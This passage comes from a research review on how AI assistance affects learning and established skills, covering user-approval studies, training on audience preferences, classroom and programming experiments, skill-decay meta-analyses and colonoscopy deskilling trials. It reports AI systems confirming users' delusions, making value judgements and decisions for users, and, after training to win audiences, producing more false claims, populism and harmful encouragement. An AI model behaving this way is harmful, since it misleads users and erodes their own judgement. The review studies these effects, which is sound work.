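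Some of the improvements were plainly useful. The rate at which the characters followed instructions rose from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent during the project. People also use these characters for entertainment and company, so the product may not displace any skill, except perhaps talking to other people. The same method would be riskier in a homework assistant, because some of the easiest ways to keep a pupil engaged might leave her less of the work to do herself.

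### Approval of conversations that take over a person's judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether people approve of exchanges that might be bad for them. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

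A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes:

- **Reality distortion:** the assistant might distort what the user believes, for example by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking whether she is a good person.
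- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, for example by having the assistant script her messages to a partner.

One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, including purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on so short a scale. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

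Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary gives rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development. Users usually asked for the responses they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom objected.

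In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had above-average approval. This was true of all three types of distortion.

When the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened, approval fell well below average for value judgements and actions. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then come back to say that they regretted it or that "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average where people had apparently adopted false beliefs. Unlike someone who regrets a message, a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know that anything went wrong and may be grateful to the assistant for revealing the conspiracy.

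Losing a skill may be more like the false belief, since it too can go unnoticed and so leave ratings high. This is only an analogy, because Sharma and colleagues measured outcomes, not capacities. They exclude the loss of skills that people don't need to see the world accurately or act on their values, and give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.

The ratings have other limitations. Users choose whether to leave one, and Anthropic thinks they do so more often after notably good or bad conversations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a response that left the decision to them. People who ask for relationship advice may also rate more generously, although Sharma and colleagues report similar patterns across topics.

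### Selecting harder against a preference model

If people approve of these conversations, training on human preferences might produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this with *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and a preference model picks the one with the highest score. Increasing $N$ selects more strongly for high scores without any retraining.

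Suppose that half of a model's responses to some prompt support disempowerment, and that a preference model chooses one of four responses. If the preference model always favoured disempowering responses, it would choose one about 94 per cent of the time, since the chance that none of the four is disempowering is $0.5^4$, or about 6 per cent. If it always avoided them, it would choose one only when all four were disempowering, which also happens about 6 per cent of the time. If it were indifferent, the rate would stay at 50 per cent however many responses it chose from.

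The researchers wrote 3,600 test conversations with Claude's help and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 32 responses, and another Claude model judged which ones supported disempowerment. The researchers compared the two extremes with a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Using the standard model to select responses more strictly had little effect on the rate of disempowering responses. The model sometimes selected a disempowering response when a better one was available, but it did not strongly favour them.

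This result deserves as much weight as the ratings because the best-of-N test compares responses to the same prompt, which is closer to what happens in training than comparing different conversations with different people. On this evidence, optimising against a standard preference model would neither fix the problem nor make it much worse.

The test's prompts were artificial, and the model that judged the responses sometimes classified them differently for no apparent reason. Choosing among 32 responses can find only behaviour that the model writing them already produces fairly often, whereas training can make rare behaviour common. Anthropic had also trained the standard preference model for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a company trained directly on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI partly did.

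### Training for sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports an experiment that includes the training step. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

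They measured the gain by the trained model's win rate against the original, where 50 per cent would mean the two were equally good. Another model checked each message against its source for false or harmful content. The abstract pairs some gains with drawbacks from a different model or training method, so the table below takes both from the same model and method, using the results for text feedback.

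| Task | Model | Win rate above 50% (points) | Messages with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. The largest increase was for Qwen on social media, where disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, the figure quoted in the abstract. The rate nearly tripled, but from a low base, and more than 95 per cent of the posts still passed the check. Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts.

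The audiences chose between messages without seeing the source material, so they had no direct way to reward accuracy. Accuracy was therefore an unmentioned feature in the sense of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and El and Zou's results mostly fit what that theorem suggests. But accuracy stayed well above its minimum after this short training, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Leaving something out of the reward puts it at risk, but what happens to it also depends on the model and the task.

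A simulated audience's preferences could differ from those of real people, and El and Zou checked for this in one case. They showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, and people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated result of 55.9 per cent. They did not run this check for the elections or social media tasks.

### The untested link to unaided skill

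None of these studies trained a system on ratings, acceptances or return visits and then tested what its users could do without it. Cursor measured acceptances, surviving edits and complaints. Meta measured engagement, Sharma and colleagues measured features of conversations, and El and Zou measured the accuracy of messages. Liu and colleagues did test people unaided, but they compared people who had an assistant with people who didn't, and did not vary the assistant's training.

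There is good evidence that these signals change how products behave, and that none of them directly rewards a user's unaided skill. The claim that training on them reduces that skill is still an inference. An experiment could test it by randomly giving people one of two versions of the same assistant, only one of which is trained to raise acceptances, and testing everyone without help before and after. Companies already assign users randomly in their A/B tests. They would have to add the unaided tests, and probably run the experiment for longer than Meta's seven days, since a skill may take months to build or fade.

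## How AI help can replace the practice that builds a skill

Several research teams have tested whether people learn less when an AI assistant is available. They gave some learners an assistant, took it away, and compared their unaided work with that of learners who had never had one. Some teams found that the learners who had used an assistant did worse, while others found that they did better. The parts of a task that an assistant takes over may help explain why the results differ.

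### Which steps of a task teach

One of the hardest practice problems that Liu and colleagues set was (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). A pupil who solves it alone first plans to work out each bracket before multiplying. She has to recall that fractions need a common denominator before she can add or subtract them, and then do the arithmetic, which gives 7/12 × 7/10 = 49/120. She also has to watch for mistakes. If she subtracts the tops and bottoms separately, she gets 4/2 for the first bracket. She may notice that taking something away from 5/6 can't leave 2, and then she has to find the step that went wrong.

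Fan treats planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting as separate tasks, any of which a person can keep or hand over to AI. Fan counts recalling, monitoring and correcting among the desirable difficulties that help people learn.

How much practice the pupil loses depends on what she asks for. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study could type "answer?" and receive the solution, so they only had to copy it. If the pupil asks what to do first, the assistant does the planning and she does the rest. If she asks whether 49/120 is right, she has already done everything except the final check.

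Even doing the final check oneself may help build a skill. Aysa Fan's review summarises an experiment by Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) with 117 university students. ChatGPT improved the students' essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or could apply to new tasks. Students with ChatGPT also monitored themselves less, according to records of their work.

### Higher practice scores, lower test scores

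The best-known experiment took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly 1,000 pupils four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes; with GPT Base, a plain chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4; or with GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution.

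Both assistants raised practice scores. Pupils with books and notes averaged 28.4 out of 100. Pupils using GPT Base scored 13.7 marks higher (48 per cent), and those using GPT Tutor scored 36.1 marks higher (127 per cent). On the exam, which everyone took without help, pupils who had used books and notes averaged 32.1. Those who had used GPT Base scored 5.4 marks lower (17 per cent). Those who had used GPT Tutor scored 0.4 marks lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and the margin of error makes a gain of more than about two marks unlikely.

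GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but pupils learned about as much as they would have from their books. According to Bastani and colleagues, pupils with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it, and those with GPT Base didn't realise they had done worse.

Liu and colleagues found a similar loss in three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Some participants practised with a GPT-5 assistant that had the correct solutions in its instructions, and others without it. Everyone then did three more problems alone and could skip any of them without penalty.

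| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, better controlled | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers wanted to include only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But the assistant could supply those answers, so assisted scores were not a reliable sign of skill. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the assistant, including people who failed an attention check. The AI group therefore probably kept some weak solvers who would have been dropped if they had worked alone.

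In the second experiment, everyone first attempted three easy problems alone, and the researchers dropped people who solved none of them. They also gave the unaided group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the test, so that both groups saw the screen change. This time they excluded about 12 per cent of each group. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant. In the third experiment, which used multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts and had similar controls, the groups differed significantly in both solving and skipping.

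Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers who were all new to Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz without AI straight afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The assistant made no significant difference to how quickly people finished the tasks.

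The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Some errors came from misusing Trio, and fixing them required understanding ideas that the quiz tested. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing faults in code). This fits the idea that people learn to find errors by dealing with their own, though Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown in advance and present it as exploratory.

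### Learners who did better after using AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and roughly 70 per cent of those did. Everyone then took a short test alone. Students without access averaged 56.3 per cent, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile.

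A week later the students took a longer test and wrote a second essay, both without AI. Those given access to AI earlier still scored 3.9 percentage points (0.21 standard deviations) higher on the test, and graders rated their essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the lasting gain is less certain than the immediate one.

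Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, which may have inflated the immediate gain. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted breaking them, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. In the second session, proctors saw no violations and no student reported any, so cheating on that test is unlikely to explain the later gain.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised experiments in which learners used AI and then took a test without it. On average, using AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so the losses described above are not typical of the literature. But many experiments in this field use systems adapted for teaching, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary chatbot.

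Some evidence of learning also comes from the workplace. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average, and that the least skilled and experienced gained 30 per cent. When the system went down, the agents kept part of their gains. The assistant's developers had trained it on text from the company's top performers, so newer agents may have learned good ways of handling a complaint by seeing them suggested many times. An outage is a realistic test of unaided work, but resolving familiar issues faster doesn't show that agents can handle new ones.

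Beginners who do better work with AI don't always keep that gain when they work without it. Riva and colleagues also describe a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no gain on average. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to see why a suggested draft was better than their own.

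### Does the outcome depend on who does the thinking?

A popular explanation for these mixed results is that people learn only when they do the thinking themselves. In Contractor and Reyes's model of this idea, a student divides her effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. Both add to her knowledge, and writing also produces the essay. If she uses AI as a tutor, she learns more from each unit of research. If she has it write the essay, her own work no longer improves the essay, so she has less reason to research or write. Doing less research also reduces the benefit she gets from tutoring. She learns more overall only if the gain from tutoring exceeds the loss from delegating.

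Students in their experiment had reasons to keep working. The researchers told them that their main task was to learn, gave them a lottery ticket for each correct test answer, and didn't let them leave early. Students with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but moved about 5 per cent of their time from writing to reading and searching. By contrast, Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as possible, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of their answers.

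Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that AI will raise learning overall, because students may use it mainly to save time in ordinary coursework. They cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which AI use lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as pupils who didn't use it scored about the same.

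Comparisons between different kinds of user also fit the explanation. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had an assistant and sorted most of them into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
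| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The top two scorers let the assistant write their code, so delegating the writing didn't stop them from learning. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it, so extra work alone wasn't enough. The higher-scoring groups all made an effort to understand. But the groups were very small, and for some of them the causation could run the other way. A programmer who was already lost would probably ask for more debugging help and also do badly on the quiz.

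The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' second experiment. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65 per cent of the test problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. All the groups had done about equally well beforehand, but on only three easy problems. The 37 people who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89 per cent, and the group that never had it solved 77 per cent. Both had practised without AI, so the 12-point difference probably reflects the kind of people who decline help. Similar differences in skill or motivation could explain some of the gap between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers.

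In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI do the work for them submitted first essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without access. A week later, their unaided essays were 0.14 standard deviations below those of the students without access. Students who used AI to work with them, mostly to explain concepts, had smaller gains that lasted better. But only about six students, 9 per cent of AI users, had AI do the work for them. Contractor and Reyes's model also predicts that students who care less about learning will delegate more, so these students might have learned less even without AI.

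To avoid this problem, researchers have to randomly assign people to different kinds of help, as Bastani and colleagues did. But their two assistants differed in more than whether they gave answers. GPT Tutor's instructions included correct solutions and common mistakes, whereas GPT Base had to solve the problems itself and gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time when asked for it. Pupils with GPT Base might have done badly on the exam because it had misled them, rather than because they had practised less.

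Bastani and colleagues compared pupils' results across problems. On practice problems where GPT Base's reasoning was often wrong, its users scored lower, but they did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problems. GPT Base's simple arithmetic slips also lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although pupils should have found the slips easier to catch. Both findings suggest that pupils were copying answers without following them.

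This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because for problems that GPT Base always got right, the same analysis estimates an exam loss of 3.5 marks with a margin of error that includes zero. Liu and colleagues' experiments help here because their assistant gave accurate answers and people still did worse afterwards.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including that of Bastani and colleagues, in which researchers randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, learners steered towards doing more of the work themselves scored higher on later tests. Three of these gains were between 0.13 and 0.22 standard deviations, and the fourth, from a structured sequence of prompts, was 0.78. In the other two experiments, steering made no clear difference. In one of these, Franco and colleagues (2026) gave students written guidance that reduced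 how often they pasted questions into the AI but didn't raise their exam scores.

Fan points out that even these experiments randomise only the help offered, not how learners use it, so the explanation remains plausible but unproven. Larger records of practice have the same limitation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. According to Fan, signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller skill gains for people who used AI in place of practice, but not for those who used it alongside practice. However, the programmers chose how to use AI, and the more committed ones may have chosen differently.

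AI help can also leave too much of the thinking to the learner. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of AI feedback in a semester-long trial with 329 students, which Fan reviews. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when they received direct advice as when they received only prompts to reflect. Novices often didn't know what to do with the prompts. The trial didn't measure later skill, but the result fits Bjork and Bjork's point that a difficulty helps only if the learner can respond to it.

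The explanation therefore seems to hold only when the learner can manage the thinking and the later task requires it. This would help explain the gains at Middlebury, where the AI mainly saved students writing, while the tests covered facts and mechanisms that they learned by reading and asking questions. In the fraction experiments, the assistant could do exactly what the test later required. But the Middlebury students' later essays were also somewhat better, so saving them some writing doesn't seem to have damaged their writing over a single session.

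### Lost learning or a disrupted routine?

Liu and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin all tested people soon after taking the assistant away. A low score at that point might mean that a person had learned less, or that they were unsettled by the change or didn't feel like going back to slower work.

In each of Liu and colleagues' experiments, people who had been given AI skipped more problems and solved fewer than those who had not. The difference in skip rates was about half the difference in solve rates (9 percentage points against 17, 3 against 6, and 7 against 13). Some people presumably skipped problems they would have got wrong anyway, but giving up could still account for a good part of the gap in solve rates. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels harder after an assistant has solved problems in seconds.

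Adults who learned fractions at school are also unlikely to have forgotten them in fifteen minutes. They missed some practice that might have refreshed their memory, which is much less serious than losing the skill. The sidebars in the second and third experiments controlled for a change on the screen, but losing worked examples or reading tips is less of a shock than losing a source of answers. The results are better evidence that AI help affects what people do next than that it erodes an established skill.

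A disrupted routine is a less convincing explanation of Shen and Tamkin's result. None of the programmers had used Trio before, so they had to learn it during the session, and the quiz was new to both groups. In the Turkish school, every pupil had to give up either an assistant or a set of notes for the exam. The sessions followed the same format four times, so pupils would have come to expect this. In both cases, it seems more likely that people had learned less.

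A longer delay makes disruption an even less likely explanation. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test after 45 days. Fan reports that students who had unrestricted use of the chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who studied traditionally. Annoyance at losing an assistant is unlikely to last six weeks. A single test can't show whether the students learned less or forgot faster, but either would leave them knowing less.

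The Middlebury students who had used AI were still slightly ahead after a week, so not all delayed tests favour working alone. The two experiments differed in task, setting and length of delay, so it isn't clear whether a gain seen at one week would last six weeks. Contractor and Reyes also held study time fixed, which removed one of the main ways AI might reduce practice.

Outside the laboratory, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), whose work Fan summarises, analysed 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer. Their scores on later supervised tests of retention fell, while their unsupervised scores rose. Other things changed over the same period, so ChatGPT may not be the whole cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if students were using it to finish sooner and practising less.

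## How established skills fade when AI does the work

Most experiments on AI and learning tested people who were learning a new skill. Experienced workers already have the skill and risk losing it. People get worse at things they stop doing, and psychologists measured how much worse long before AI could do the work.

### How quickly unused skills fade

A widely used estimate comes from a meta-analysis of 53 articles by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. In a typical study, researchers trained people, tested them, left them for a time without practice and tested them again. Arthur and colleagues expressed the change in standard deviations:

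$$d = \frac{M_{\text{later}} - M_{\text{trained}}}{SD}$$

$M_{\text{trained}}$ is the average score just after training, and $M_{\text{later}}$ is the average after the gap. According to the abstract, $d$ was −0.01 immediately after training and −1.4 after more than a year without use. If scores follow a normal distribution, a $d$ of −1.4 means that the average person after the gap scores below about 92 per cent of people who have just finished training.

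The one-year figure rests on very little data. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, uses the trend to estimate how fast people lose skills that they hand over to a tool, but the original results are uneven:

| Time without practice | Data points | Average $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
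| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Only three data points, covering 275 people, come from gaps of more than a year, and their average is closer to −1.3 than to −1.4. Losses were already about one standard deviation within the first week, but smaller in studies that waited one to three months. This is probably because studies with different gaps also used different tasks, so the table doesn't show how any one skill declines over time.

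The type of task made a clearer difference. Losses averaged 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 on physical ones. Losses in accuracy were about three times as large as losses in speed. Much of the work people now delegate to AI, such as reading scans or checking contracts, is cognitive and depends on accuracy.

A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), has far more data, with 1,344 effects from 457 reports, but covers only skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations with each month of disuse, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. An earlier thesis on the same question, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*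 (Tatel, 2023), cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification.

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 effects from research relevant to workplaces and found a less regular decline. The average loss was 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship to how long the skills had gone unused. Disuse weakens skills, but these averages can't predict how fast a particular worker will lose a particular skill.

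Arthur and colleagues' results may also exaggerate the risk for professionals. About 88 per cent of their data came from laboratories, where people had usually just learned the task. A radiologist with twenty years' experience has kept practising long after first reading scans correctly. Earlier reviews treated such *overlearning* as the main protection against decay, although Arthur and colleagues had too little data to confirm this. The studies also required a complete break from practice, whereas someone who uses AI usually still does part of the work, or does all of it on some days.

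### Pilots, drivers and accountants

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how operators of automated industrial plants and aircraft lose skills through disuse. Engineers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But an operator who only watches loses the fine timing she had when she controlled the process by hand, and she finds it harder to recall facts she seldom needs. When she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual but has less than she used to. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

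She also pointed out that the operators of her day had learned to run their plants by hand before automation arrived, and that their successors would not have that experience.

Evidence from aviation supports part of this account. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) linked heavy automation to weaker manual flying among airline pilots. Krakauer summarises the research on pilots as finding that manual skill is linked to recent practice rather than total flying experience. If so, a captain with thousands of hours, most of them on autopilot, could fly worse by hand than a junior colleague who flew manually last week.

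Satellite navigation is a less clear example. Krakauer contrasts it with paper maps, which leave people with knowledge of an area even after the map is gone. People who use satellite navigation tend to form poorer spatial memories, which Krakauer attributes to their not being able to see how the device turns a position into a route. The poorer memories could reflect failed skill formation, if drivers who follow spoken directions never learn a city's layout, or deskilling, if they get worse at finding their way in general. People with a poor sense of direction also have more reason to use the device, so a simple comparison of users and non-users can't show whether the poor spatial skills or the device use came first.

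In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described a group of accountants, who are closer to today's office workers. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that they had used an automated accounting system, which did not involve AI, for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The case shows that professionals can lose working knowledge this way, but it covers only one group after a very long period of disuse, so it doesn't show how common or how quick the loss is.

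Workers may never need the old skill again. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

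### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most direct evidence on how AI affects established skills comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps, called *adenomas*, can develop into cancer. AI software analyses the video as the doctor works and marks possible polyps on the screen.

Hospitals judge endoscopists by their *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. This behavioural metric is a proxy for how well a doctor searches the bowel and how many cancers she prevents, since patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

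In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. After introducing AI in late 2021, the centres switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

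The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But several other things changed between the two periods, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of AI.

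Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the study didn't record how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear fall, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and in more than a third of cases they didn't know why the patient had come.

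Part of the fall could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest rates before AI, 39.7 and 29.4 per cent, had drops of 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points. Rates at the other two started at about 22 per cent and fell by less.

In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was no higher than their unaided rate in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI made up for only part of the skill it had eroded. If they are right, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI, because regular exposure to it has already weakened the skills of doctors in the unaided group. A simpler possibility is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI. To separate these explanations,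 researchers would need to compare these clinics with similar ones that had no AI during the same months, or assign doctors to AI at random.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors probably didn't lose their skills through disuse. They had decades of practice and were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people's eyes moved less when AI was marking polyps. In a letter, the endoscopists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov interpret this as doctors waiting for the software's cues instead of searching systematically.

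In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors had shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation". It is plausible, but Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure those other parts. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (October 2026) found no other direct evidence on unaided skill after exposure to AI and classed Budzyń and colleagues' study as an early signal.

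### When the AI was taken away

Sánchez's search missed a Norwegian trial published in June. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. Six of the endoscopists had each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven were less experienced.

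With AI, the less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5 per cent of colonoscopies, up from 31.9 per cent before they had it. After the AI was removed, the rate was 36.3 per cent, but their patients in that phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the rate was about the same as at the start. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed in any phase.

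| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Timing of the later unaided work | On AI-free days, while AI was in use on others | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided rate, experienced | 28.4% → 22.4% | 28.3% → 27.2% |
| Unaided rate, less experienced | Not studied | 31.9% → 36.3% |

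The difference in timing may explain the conflicting results. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors' unaided performance might drop while they regularly use AI and recover once they stop. This pattern would fit a habit of waiting for the software better than it would fit forgotten knowledge, which would probably take longer to return.

The outcome measures could also matter. If the Polish doctors mainly missed tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure would not detect a similar loss, because it ignores polyps under 5 mm. It also relies on doctors' own estimates of size and includes polyps that are not adenomas.

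The experienced Norwegians may not have relied much on the AI in the first place. Their detection rate did not rise with AI (it was 26.7 per cent), and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and made little use of it. Those doctors would have kept searching for themselves instead of relying on the marks on the screen.

The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For its experienced group, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. For the Polish study, it runs from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6. If the two measures are roughly comparable, a loss of two to five points would fit both studies. With about 1,050 procedures by the experienced group in each phase, the Norwegian trial had roughly a 90 per cent chance of detecting a six-point fall in that group but only about a one-in-three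 chance of detecting a three-point fall, even before allowing for differences between doctors.

The evidence on the less experienced group is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures in each phase, but these doctors did only 476 in the last one, and three of them did 25 or fewer. On average, their last phase came about 17 months after their first. Trainees normally improve over that time, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian trial had no comparison group without AI.

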